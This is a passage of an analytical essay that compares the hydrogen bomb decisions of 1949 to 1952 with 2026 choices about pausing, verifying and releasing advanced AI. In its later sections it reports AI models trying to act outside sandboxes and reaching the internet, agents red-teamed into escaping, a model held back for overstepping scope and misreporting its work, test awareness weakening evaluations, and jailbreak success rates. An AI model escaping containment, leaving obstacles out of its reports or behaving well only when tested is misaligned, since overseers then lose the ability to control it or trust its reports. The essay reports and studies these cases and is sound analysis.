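Giving every laboratory a veto would create the opposite problem, stopping 41 per cent of the beneficial projects. A majority vote would prevent most errors of both kinds, but only if the laboratories accepted the result. The calculation assumes that the laboratories err independently. If they all relied on the same study, the chance of a mistaken publication would be 10 per cent however many laboratories there were. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay by a critic, points out that Bostrom and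 his co-authors conceded that the historical record does not clearly support their principle.

A few mistaken actors can push a careful one into deploying too. If five rivals each have a 10 per cent chance of deploying during the wait, r is 41 per cent. Waiting is then worth about 4.7 if v is 0, which is more than the 4 from deploying now, but only about 3.1 if v is −4. In the second case the careful developer would deploy as well, even though it has learned nothing that makes the technology look safer.

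### The hydrogen bomb and the advisers of 1949

On 5 October 1949, less than two weeks after Truman announced the Soviet atomic test, Lewis Strauss urged an intensive effort to build a hydrogen bomb. Strauss was one of the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear programme. In a memorandum in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949* (1949), the commissioners described a bomb that would obliterate 100 square miles or more and acknowledged that they could not make the final decision themselves.

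They consulted their scientific advisers, the General Advisory Committee (1949), which met on 29 and 30 October, chaired by Oppenheimer. The committee thought an imaginative and concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years, but it saw no way to find out whether a design would work except by exploding one. It also warned that once the problem of starting fusion was solved, the bomb could be made as large as anyone could deliver, because the extra fuel was cheap.

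All eight members present hoped that nobody would develop the weapon, but they disagreed about what the United States should promise. Oppenheimer, Conant and four others wanted an unconditional commitment not to build it. They argued that an American Super would not deter the Soviet Union from making one, and that if the Soviets used theirs, the United States could retaliate with its large stock of atomic bombs about as effectively as with a Super. They also hoped to set an example of restraint.

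Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi agreed that the weapon was "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". In a minority annex, they proposed inviting other nations to join a pledge not to develop it. They believed the United States could probably detect another country's test, even without inspectors, and could retaliate with atomic bombs if a country broke the pledge.

In the model's terms, both groups argued that v was tolerable because the atomic stockpile limited the damage from coming second. Fermi and Rabi also proposed a way to lower r and detect any rise in it. Their plan was stronger because it did not depend on the Soviet Union following an example.

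*In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) shows that Oppenheimer and Conant supported work on the hydrogen bomb, known as the Super, from early 1947 until September 1949. After the Soviet atomic test, they opposed building it even if the Soviets did, whereas Fermi reluctantly concluded that America would then have to build it too. Edward Teller was the most consistent supporter. He told Fermi in October 1945 that if the weapon was possible, "it is out of our powers to prevent it", and that Americans could delay it only by some years.

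### "Can the Russians do it?"

Three of the five commissioners, including the chairman, David Lilienthal, opposed going ahead. Truman asked Lilienthal, Secretary of State Dean Acheson and Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson to advise him. McGeorge Bundy, who was later secretary to Oppenheimer's disarmament panel, reconstructed what followed in a 1982 essay in The New York Review of Books.

Acheson spoke to Oppenheimer and Conant but could not see why American restraint would lead to Soviet restraint. His own advisers all assumed that the Soviets were going ahead. The Joint Chiefs of Staff told Truman that it would be intolerable for the Soviet Union to have the hydrogen bomb if the United States did not. When Truman's three advisers brought him their recommendation on 31 January 1950, the meeting lasted seven minutes. Truman asked whether the Russians could do it, everyone nodded, and he said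 that in that case there was no choice.

The nods showed that r was above zero, but that alone justifies going ahead only if v is extremely low. Strauss thought v was that low. He believed that if the United States had waited for a Soviet test before starting, it might never have had time to catch up. If v is −100 and r is above 3.7 per cent, waiting is worse than acting.

Secrecy made it hard for officials to estimate v. George Kennan, who headed the State Department's planning staff, never knew how many atomic bombs the United States had or how powerful they were. Yet the case for restraint depended on those bombs for protection. The public took almost no part in the debate, and Truman hurried his decision partly because newspapers had begun to write about it.

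Acheson also removed a way to decide in stages. A paragraph in his draft would have postponed the decision on development until scientists had studied whether the weapon was feasible, but he cut it as a concession to Johnson. In March, Truman secretly ordered an all-out effort.

### What coming second would have cost

The United States tested its first large thermonuclear device on 1 November 1952, and the Soviet Union followed in August 1953. The physicist Herbert York later compared the two programmes in *The Advisors* and concluded that even if the Americans had done nothing until the Soviet test, they would have had time to build weapons roughly equal to the Soviets'. The much larger American atomic stockpile would have protected the country in the meantime.

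York was in effect arguing that v was close to the value of going first. In the example, if coming second were worth 3, waiting would be better unless the Soviet Union was more than 80 per cent likely to act. His evidence is much better than Strauss's because it comes from what the two programmes did. But Truman did not have it in January 1950, when nobody knew how to make the weapon.

Bundy accepted York's technical case and still thought Truman had chosen correctly between the options he was given. He argued that no president could have survived politically if he had held back alone and the Soviets had then appeared to break through. But he objected that nobody had offered Truman a third option, an agreement between the two governments not to test thermonuclear weapons while both continued theoretical work. Neither government could be sure of having a weapon without a test, and the Americans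 had detected the Soviet atomic explosion of 1949 from outside Soviet territory.

This was close to what Fermi and Rabi had proposed, but nobody asked them to develop the idea and they did not press it. We don't know whether Stalin would have agreed. Bundy found no sign of Soviet hesitation about the weapon, but he also found no case of either government raising an alternative with the other.

### The proposal to postpone the first test

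Vannevar Bush revived the idea in 1952 while serving on a State Department disarmament panel chaired by Oppenheimer. According to the State Department's *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament* (1952), he suggested on 6 May that the United States promise not to test a hydrogen bomb if the Soviet Union promised the same. Americans could then learn, without inspecting Soviet territory, whether the Soviets kept their word. He offered this as an illustration rather than a firm proposal. The panel later advised the government to postpone its first test.

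The test came three days before a presidential election. At Oppenheimer's security hearing in 1954, Bush said he had not wanted an incoming president to take office with the test already done. He also thought the test had ended the chance of a self-policing agreement with the Soviet Union, the only kind he considered possible at the time.

A short delay would have done little military harm. The thermonuclear device weighed about 80 tons and was not a usable weapon. Even after a successful test, officials expected to need some 18 months to add thermonuclear bombs to the stockpile. In hindsight, the United States could have postponed its test by six months and still been ahead of the Soviet test of August 1953. If Stalin had refused an agreement or cheated on it, the device would have been ready to fire.

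John Ferguson of the State Department's planning staff objected to Bush's idea at the May meeting. The United States had insisted that disarmament must begin with disclosure and verification, and he feared that an agreement without inspectors would lead people to believe that inspection was unnecessary. His objection is weak against a ban on very large explosions, which other countries can detect, though it has some force for agreements about stockpiles, which a government can hide. In October Secretary of Defense Robert Lovett told his colleagues to put the idea of postponement out of their minds, and the test went ahead on schedule.

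Testing first may also have helped the Soviet Union. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025), fallout from the American test may well have shown Soviet scientists that the fusion fuel had burned under strong compression, which was the essential secret of the design. British scientists learned this from fallout after the Soviet test of 1955. A government that tests early to stay ahead can therefore shorten its own lead.

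### AI developers and the pace of development

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Unlike the old rule, the new one depends on r. But if every developer adopts it and none has a significant lead, none will pause, even if they all consider their safeguards inadequate.

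A July letter by employees was titled "Pacing the Frontier". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took up the phrase in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others. Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match that commitment and that Elon Musk posted "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

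Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outsiders observe them, which is easier than promising to slow down. Observation could be enough if the companies are racing mainly because they distrust one another. If each expects to gain more by going first than by waiting together, they would also need a penalty for breaking an agreement to wait.

Governments have done less. Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported a plan, announced on 25 September, for the United States and China to hold talks and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Such a channel could keep an accident from becoming a crisis, but it would not show either government that the other was holding back. The day after the announcement, President Donald Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

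### What verification would have to show

Monitoring makes waiting safer if it gives enough warning to respond. Suppose that it reveals a rival's move in time with probability d, and that whoever waited can then deploy and still get 4. Waiting is better as long as

r < 4/(4 + (1 − d)(4 − v))

| Value of being left behind (v) | No monitoring | 90% chance of timely warning | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
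| 0 | 50% | 91% | 99% |
| −4 | 33% | 83% | 98% |
| −100 | 3.7% | 28% | 79% |

Monitoring can also make a rival less likely to cheat. Suppose again that both sides get 8 by waiting, and that a side that deploys alone gets 10, but only 4 if the other side notices in time and responds. Cheating is then worthwhile only if the chance of timely detection is below one third. The more decisive people believe a technology to be, the more reliable verification must be. If deploying alone were worth 100 instead of 10, detection would have to be about 96 per cent certain to deter cheating.

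A warning is timely only if the rival needs longer to finish the weapon or system than the other side needs to respond. This favoured a ban on hydrogen bomb tests, because a country had to test the weapon before it could rely on it, and the work still needed after a first test would have given the other side many months to respond. The release of an AI model does not give the same warning, because a developer can use the model internally before releasing it, including to build the next one. Inspectors would therefore have to check training and internal use as well as releases.

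A leader would also need to know that its followers will not overtake it during the pause, while the followers would need to know that the leader has stopped and is not secretly extending its advantage. If the rivals are governments, each would need to see the other's military projects as well as its companies, and to trust the inspectors. Evaluators who report only to an American company or the American government would give Beijing little reason to wait.

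At the May 1952 meeting, Allen Dulles, then at the CIA, suggested starting with a trial in which the United States and the Soviet Union would each open one factory or armament installation to a neutral United Nations commission, to find out whether inspection was feasible and whether both countries were sincere. The American and Chinese governments could try something similar with one data centre each. They would learn whether inspectors could tell what kind of model a data centre was training, but not what was happening in the data centres that stayed closed.

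## Releasing advanced AI in steps, and how far 1945 is a guide

An atomic bomb is either used or not, but an AI developer can release a model in stages. At each stage, the developer can learn more from how people use the model, but mistakes also become harder to undo.

| Who can use the model | What the developer can still do | What it cannot take back |
|---|---|---|
| Its own staff | Stop every copy, retrain the model or delete it | Anything the model did to systems outside the company |
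| Selected partners | End a partner's access | What partners have learned, including flaws in other people's software |
| The public, through the developer's servers | Refuse some requests, ban users, withdraw the model | Answers, programs and attack code that users have saved |
| Anyone, with open weights | Publish a better version | The copies, and whatever people do to alter them |

Irreversible harm can begin at the first stage. OpenAI found a new risk when its staff used a model designed to work on one task for a long time. When earlier models reached the limits of their sandbox, an isolated computing environment, they stopped and returned to the user. The new model often kept trying, and sometimes looked for ways to act outside the sandbox. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), OpenAI has since built a central system called Control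 Room that monitors its models' tasks and can stop them. Such a system can limit the damage from an intrusion but can't reverse it. Theft is another danger, because someone who steals a model's weights can use them as freely as someone who downloads open ones.

A developer can switch off a model on its own servers, but this becomes harder once other companies have built products on it, which is the entrenchment that Collingridge described. Restricting what the model will do is usually easier than switching it off.

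In the earlier worked example, full use at once was worth 10 over two periods if adoption was reversible and 4 if it was not. Releasing a model through the developer's servers resembles the reversible case, and publishing its weights resembles the irreversible one. Publishing the weights is then better only if it adds more than 3 in each period.

Open weights let researchers examine the model directly and let users keep sensitive data on their own machines, and no company can cut users off. Withdrawing a hosted model may not end all the harm, since users keep what they have saved. If half the harm continued, the hosted release would be worth 7, and the extra benefit of open weights would need to exceed only 1.5 per period. The case for keeping control is weaker still if someone else has already published an equally capable model.

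### GPT-2 and the next size up

OpenAI made an early attempt at staged release in 2019 with GPT-2, a model that generates text. It feared that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others online and automate spam, so in February it published only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters. It released versions with 355 million and 774 million parameters in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November.

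OpenAI studied the risks with outside researchers in the months between releases. In a survey by a team at Cornell University, readers gave text from the full model a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the version published in August. OpenAI also reported seeing no strong evidence of misuse so far. That was weak evidence about how people would use a larger version, but the small difference in credibility was a reason to expect little extra harm from releasing it.

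OpenAI released the weights of every version, so it could not withdraw any of them. The staging preserved only the choice of whether to publish the next size, and other people could take that choice away by publishing an equivalent model first. In August two graduate students from Brown University published their own reproduction of the full model.

### Mythos Preview and the flaws nobody had time to fix

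In April 2026, Anthropic chose not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public, citing the model's large increase in capabilities. In announcing *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company claimed that AI models could now surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. In OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Anthropic feared that such abilities would soon reach people who would not use them safely.

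It gave the model to 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. They were to repair their own systems before attackers had similar tools. According to the first update on Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by 22 May.

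Repairs were much slower. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, many of them volunteers, and the maintainers had patched 75. Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws. About 1,280 serious flaws were therefore known but apparently unpatched, although Anthropic may have missed some patches and it was still early in the usual 90-day period for repairs. A few maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly.

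A laboratory test could have shown how many flaws the model finds, but not how many the maintainers can repair in a month. Anthropic learned this by letting partners use the model, on a scale small enough that it could still decide who had access. But the partners' work also created a new danger, because anyone who steals a list of unrepaired flaws can exploit them without the model.

Anthropic set no date for wider release, but made it conditional on safeguards that could detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs. It planned to try these first on a less capable model. In May it thought no company, including itself, had strong enough safeguards. On 6 October it announced three tiers of access for security professionals, with its most capable models, including Claude Mythos 5.1, available in each.

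Anthropic also expected many companies to develop models as capable as Mythos Preview soon. In the earlier notation for rivals, r was high, so holding the model back would have gained little on its own. Giving it to defenders made use of Anthropic's temporary lead.

### Astra without its strongest cyber functions

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its unreleased Astra model had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability under its own safety rules. A model reaches this level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. OpenAI feared that criminals would use Astra and that Astra might attack systems without being told to.

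More testing confirmed the first suspicion. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes an attack on a well-protected web browser in which opening a page was enough to let the model run commands on the computer. OpenAI also gave Astra a set of 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs programs inside Chrome, and the model found and used two others that nobody had known about.

OpenAI nevertheless began releasing the model on 3 September. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), selected organisations received it first, and paying users and developers were to follow within days. OpenAI reserved the most advanced cyber functions for a small group of testers.

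The public version of the model still contains the withheld abilities, but safeguards restrict access to them. OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests and added programs that monitor it and can stop it. In a test of attempts to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 59 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and the other safeguards may catch requests that the model does not refuse.

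OpenAI can raise or lower this barrier because it holds the weights, and by November it had done both. Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?* reports that OpenAI offered a specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, to selected security teams. For ordinary users, it made the default limits stricter in GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November. According to Infobae, OpenAI acknowledged that this version was less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for permitted security work.

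### The model OpenAI did not release

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra before that, but held it back in late September because it wasn't as good as the company wanted at "staying within scope and authorization", as quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI was also dissatisfied with how the model told users what kind of work it had done. *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* (Kobie, 2026) reported the decision on 29 September.

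With GPT-2, OpenAI learned about each version mostly after publishing it. In this case, it found the problem before any customer had the model, so it could stop without breaking anyone's product or withdrawing anything from the public. The decision led to a delay of about seven weeks before OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra.

It is less clear that those weeks solved the problem. In OpenAI's published results, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether it behaves as intended. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, which resembles one of the reasons for holding back its predecessor. It was also a more capable attacker, running code of its own choosing in 53.5 per cent of attempts in OpenAI's tests on recent browser flaws, compared with 31.5 per cent for GPT-6 Astra.

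GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when someone was testing it, which makes good test results less informative. Suppose that a fifth of models have a dangerous flaw and a test would catch 80 per cent of them. If a model passes, the chance that it has the flaw falls to about 5 per cent. But if flawed models recognise the test half the time and then behave well, it catches only 40 per cent of them, and a model that passes has about a 13 per cent chance of being flawed.

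### Whether a developer can stop

OpenAI's decision to hold back a finished model affected only its release. The company also interrupted the training of new models twice in 2026.

The first pause followed the July intrusion at Hugging Face and lasted two weeks. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the pause was partial, and that smaller-scale training and evaluations continued in August. The largest planned runs of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful behaviour, stayed on hold longer. OpenAI restarted one of these on 28 August, after setting new security requirements. In a statement that month, OpenAI said meeting its higher standards had brought "great cost and delays" to its research.

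On 20 September OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models, after a research model had used a configuration error to reach the internet. OpenAI used the pause to look for other ways its models could escape. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, it had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems. The agents found unknown flaws in open-source software, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired these weaknesses and resumed training on 1 October. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* adds that the company barred internet access from then on.

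A leading developer can evidently stop its most advanced training for a few weeks and start again, though people often argue that competition makes even this impossible. The two pauses lasted only 25 days in total, about a twentieth of the 1.3 years that Bostrom's model recommends in several scenarios. Both came after a breach, when the company had an obvious repair to make. It would be harder to stop because of a forecast, with no agreed sign of when to start again.

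OpenAI also decided for itself what to pause and when to resume, and published its account of the September pause on 23 October. A rival willing to pause for as long as OpenAI did could have learned of the restart three weeks after it happened. Commercial pressure also continued. Bloomberg notes that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra days before Anthropic's expected stock market debut, while raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

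### Small patches and large steps

A developer may also have business reasons for releasing models in steps. Buhai (2025), in *Real Option AI*, describes a pattern of long quiet periods, bursts of small updates and occasional large changes, and explains it with a real-options model in which a firm can make either a patch or a pivot. A patch, such as a price change or a minor retraining, is cheap and easy to reverse. A pivot, such as a move to a new base model, costs more and is harder to reverse.

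The firm privately observes a number z that stands for its technical position and reputation, and z drifts and fluctuates at random. The firm does nothing while z stays between two thresholds. It patches if z falls to the lower threshold and pivots if z rises to the upper one. Each action moves z to its own target. The thresholds depend on the fixed costs of adjusting. A firm that adjusted after every small fluctuation would waste money, while one that waited too long would operate in a poor position. Buhai calls the result a release ladder with two rungs.

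Customers cannot see z, so they estimate it from test results and safety reports, which contain errors. The firm can choose how often to publish these. A customer adopts the product once their estimate of z is high enough. Each publication can make that estimate jump, and near a decision a misleading result could push it the wrong way. Buhai shows that if publishing costs the firm little enough, its best policy is to announce a short pause in publishing before it takes a large step. Because the pause is announced, customers don't read it as bad news.

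Buhai draws three predictions from the model. A developer's technical publications should become rarer and more uniform just before a major release, then increase sharply. Published performance should settle at two levels, one after patches and another after pivots. Debt should not affect the timing of patches that are easy to reverse, but it may distort the timing of pivots. The cost of undoing a pivot after a takeover limits that distortion.

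OpenAI's releases in the autumn of 2026 look a little like the ladder. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a safety document for an update, was published on 7 October. *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) followed on 26 October for the smaller GPT-6.1 Terra, and *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November for the larger release. The prediction of silence does not fit the weeks before the first Astra release, when OpenAI issued a warning about the model on 7 August, a statement on security later that month and a long account of Astra's capabilities two days before the release.

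One company's releases over a few months are too little evidence, partly because an incident can force a company to publish. A fair test would cover several developers over several years. Researchers would sort the releases into patches and pivots before seeing the publication dates, then count the release notes, test reports and safety notices each developer published in the month before each release. If publications fell no further before pivots than before patches, the model's explanation of why developers go silent would be wrong.

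Reversibility in this model means how easily the firm can undo its own decision, regardless of harm to outsiders. A patch that the firm can easily reverse might still help someone write an attack that nobody can undo. The predicted silence would also come when outsiders most need test results, before the step that is hardest to reverse.

### Demonstrating what a model can do

The Franck Report proposed demonstrating the bomb's power without attacking anyone. AI developers can do something similar by publishing evaluations, simulating attacks or letting outsiders test a model. As in 1945, whether a demonstration works depends on who it is meant to convince and what it is meant to convince them of.

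Mythos Preview was meant to alarm the people who maintain software, and a single real flaw in their own code is excellent evidence for that purpose because they can check it themselves. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing the model. Governments can learn from simulated attacks what the model could do to a whole network. The UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multi-stage attacks.

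The wider public has had to take more on trust. The security expert Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, called Anthropic's refusal to release details a big problem, and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Anthropic answers that publishing an unrepaired flaw would put users at risk. Both have a point, and Anthropic found a partial solution. For many flaws it published a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a document. Nobody can work backwards from the code to the document, but once Anthropic reveals the document, anyone can check that the two match. A match proves that Anthropic had the details when it published the hash, but not that a model found the flaw without human help.

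Nobody in 1945 had a comparable way to prove that the United States had the bomb without revealing anything useful to a rival. It is harder to show that an AI model is safe than that it is dangerous, because one working attack proves that the model can carry it out, but a series of harmless runs can miss rare misbehaviour, just as a small pilot can miss a rare injury.

Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI tested models for misbehaviour by giving them very difficult hacking tasks and leaving tempting targets in the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach those targets in 56 per cent of tests, and Astra never did. This is good evidence of improvement under the conditions OpenAI tested. But a model may leave bait alone because it recognises it as bait, and according to thezvi, Astra was highly aware of being tested. In a similar test, GPT-6 Cyber stayed within its limits 99.93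 per cent of the time. At that rate, it would overstep about 700 times in a million tasks with the same temptation.

Outside testers can look for dangers that the developer has missed or would prefer not to find. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes evaluations of the model's behaviour by the UK institute and Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception by AI. NDTV reports that in October METR and Redwood Research, which had already examined the Hugging Face incident, found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. These results deserve more weight than a company's own, but their value depends on what the testers may examine, how long they have and whether they can publish without permission. A foreign government would also need testers who don't answer to a company or a rival state.

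### Whether a demonstration helps rivals

Demonstrating an AI model gives rivals less than releasing its weights would, but it still shows them that a result is possible and where to look. Public tests may help them more by giving developers a score to improve. Anthropic supported two, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, which measure how well a model turns flaws into attacks. Mythos Preview led both in May, and by September Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench.

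This does not show that the demonstration accelerated OpenAI's work. Astra's abilities probably came largely from general progress in programming, as Anthropic says those of Mythos Preview did, and OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen parts of the test during training. Anthropic also reported that Project Glasswing led many other organisations to check their software with models that were already public. If rivals would have developed similar abilities within months, an early demonstration does little harm and gives defenders time. If they would otherwise have needed years, keeping quiet might be better, as Franck and his colleagues argued it would be with the bomb if international control was hopeless.

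The demonstrator also has to choose how much to show. Describing a repaired flaw can teach defenders what to look for, but publishing a working attack on an unrepaired one gives whoever reads it first a way to exploit it.

### The bomb and AI compared

Several writers have looked to the bomb for guidance on AI. The main differences between the cases affect how much of that guidance applies.

| | The bomb in 1945 | Advanced AI in 2026 |
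|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Very few people outside the project knew of it | Companies sell their models but keep weights and training methods private |
| Number of actors | One government had a working bomb | Several companies compete, in more than one country |
| Civilian benefit | The bomb itself had none | The same model can write, repair and attack software |
| Copying | Every bomb needed scarce material from huge factories | Copying a model costs almost nothing, though running it takes computers |
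| Speed of learning | One test and two attacks within 24 days | Developers can test and update models every few weeks |
| Pressure | A war was killing thousands of people a day | Companies and governments fear falling behind |

Katja Grace, in *Leó Szilárd and the Danger of Nuclear Weapons* (2015), examined Szilard's early efforts as a possible precedent for dealing with a risk from AI years in advance. Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and later assigned a patent on it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. In 1939 he asked other physicists not to publish results that could help Germany build a bomb, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway. In 1940 physicists in America began withholding papers, including a measurement showing that pure graphite would work in a reactor. German physicists had wrongly rejected graphite and relied on heavy water,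 which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much this mistake held them back.

Szilard's experience supports keeping particular results secret even after the general idea is known, because one missing measurement may have mattered more than all the published theory. The same reasoning supports withholding an unrepaired flaw or a method of attack, but it gives less support to keeping a whole capability secret. Szilard failed at first because one group out of a handful refused to withhold its results, and AI has far more groups. OpenAI kept the full GPT-2 to itself for nine months, but the students from Brown had reproduced it after six.

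In *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe studied the attempts between 1944 and 1951 to put nuclear weapons under international control. They found that radical plans can win broad support when a technology threatens everyone's survival, but that the support may be shallow or cynical. They also concluded that secrecy may do harm, that experts need political skill to have influence, and that governments are more likely to muddle through than to follow a grand strategy.

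The warning about shallow support applies well to AI. Ten of twelve delegates voted for the Baruch Plan in 1946, yet it was never adopted. In September 2026 the heads of competing AI companies praised the idea of pacing development, which committed them to even less than a vote would have. The partial pauses, revised rules and postponed releases of that year also look more like muddling through than strategy. But Baruch was asking the United States to give up a monopoly and the Soviet Union to accept inspectors before it had its own bomb. No AI developer has a monopoly to give up, which removes one obstacle to an agreement but adds another, because every serious competitor would have to join.

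Copying also makes control harder than it was in 1946. An inspector who counted every uranium plant could have estimated how many bombs a country could build. Inspectors could also count the large data centres needed to train an advanced model, but once its weights leak or the developer publishes them, people can run it on computers around the world. Controls on AI therefore have to work before the weights spread, whereas controls on the bomb could still have limited production after countries had learned how to build it.

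In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022), Toby Ord, who co-wrote *Probing the Improbable*, looked for insights that would apply to similarly important technologies. Scientists had joined the bomb project because they feared Germany would get the bomb first. Late in 1944 an American intelligence mission found that Germany was nowhere near having one, but the work went on, and the physicist Joseph Rotblat was almost alone in leaving Los Alamos because of the finding.

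AI companies are less likely to make that mistake, because they can buy and test one another's products. But unreleased models are harder to judge, and the disagreement between Schneier and Anthropic about Mythos suggests that companies may still misjudge how far ahead they are. A developer that says it is hurrying because of a rival should therefore check whether that reason still holds before each new step. The Manhattan Project's leaders did not do this when the German threat disappeared.

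The order of 25 July 1945 let the bombing continue unless Truman intervened. A developer can instead let each approval cover one group of users and then expire, so that any further release needs a new decision based on the latest evidence. This lesson does not depend on the differences in the table, and it is easier to apply to AI than it was in the war because the steps are smaller and more information arrives between them. It will not help if the developer sets the date of the next release before seeing the results of the last one.

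The main limit on the comparison with 1945 is that advanced AI has civilian benefits. Withholding a model from everyone also withholds it from the people who repair software, whereas withholding the bomb would have deprived nobody of a medicine or a useful tool. Anthropic could give Mythos Preview to defenders first. Nobody could have done the same in 1945, because the bomb could not protect a city from another bomb. The comparison therefore fits the decision to publish a dangerous model's weights, which nobody can reverse, better than it fits a limited release through a company's servers.

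Supporters of the bomb could point to the people dying each week the war went on. A developer that refuses to wait should be able to name the harm from delay as specifically. Anthropic could do so for Project Glasswing, since each week of delay left serious flaws open to attack. A competitor's approaching stock market debut makes delay expensive for a company, but that alone does not mean anyone else would be harmed.
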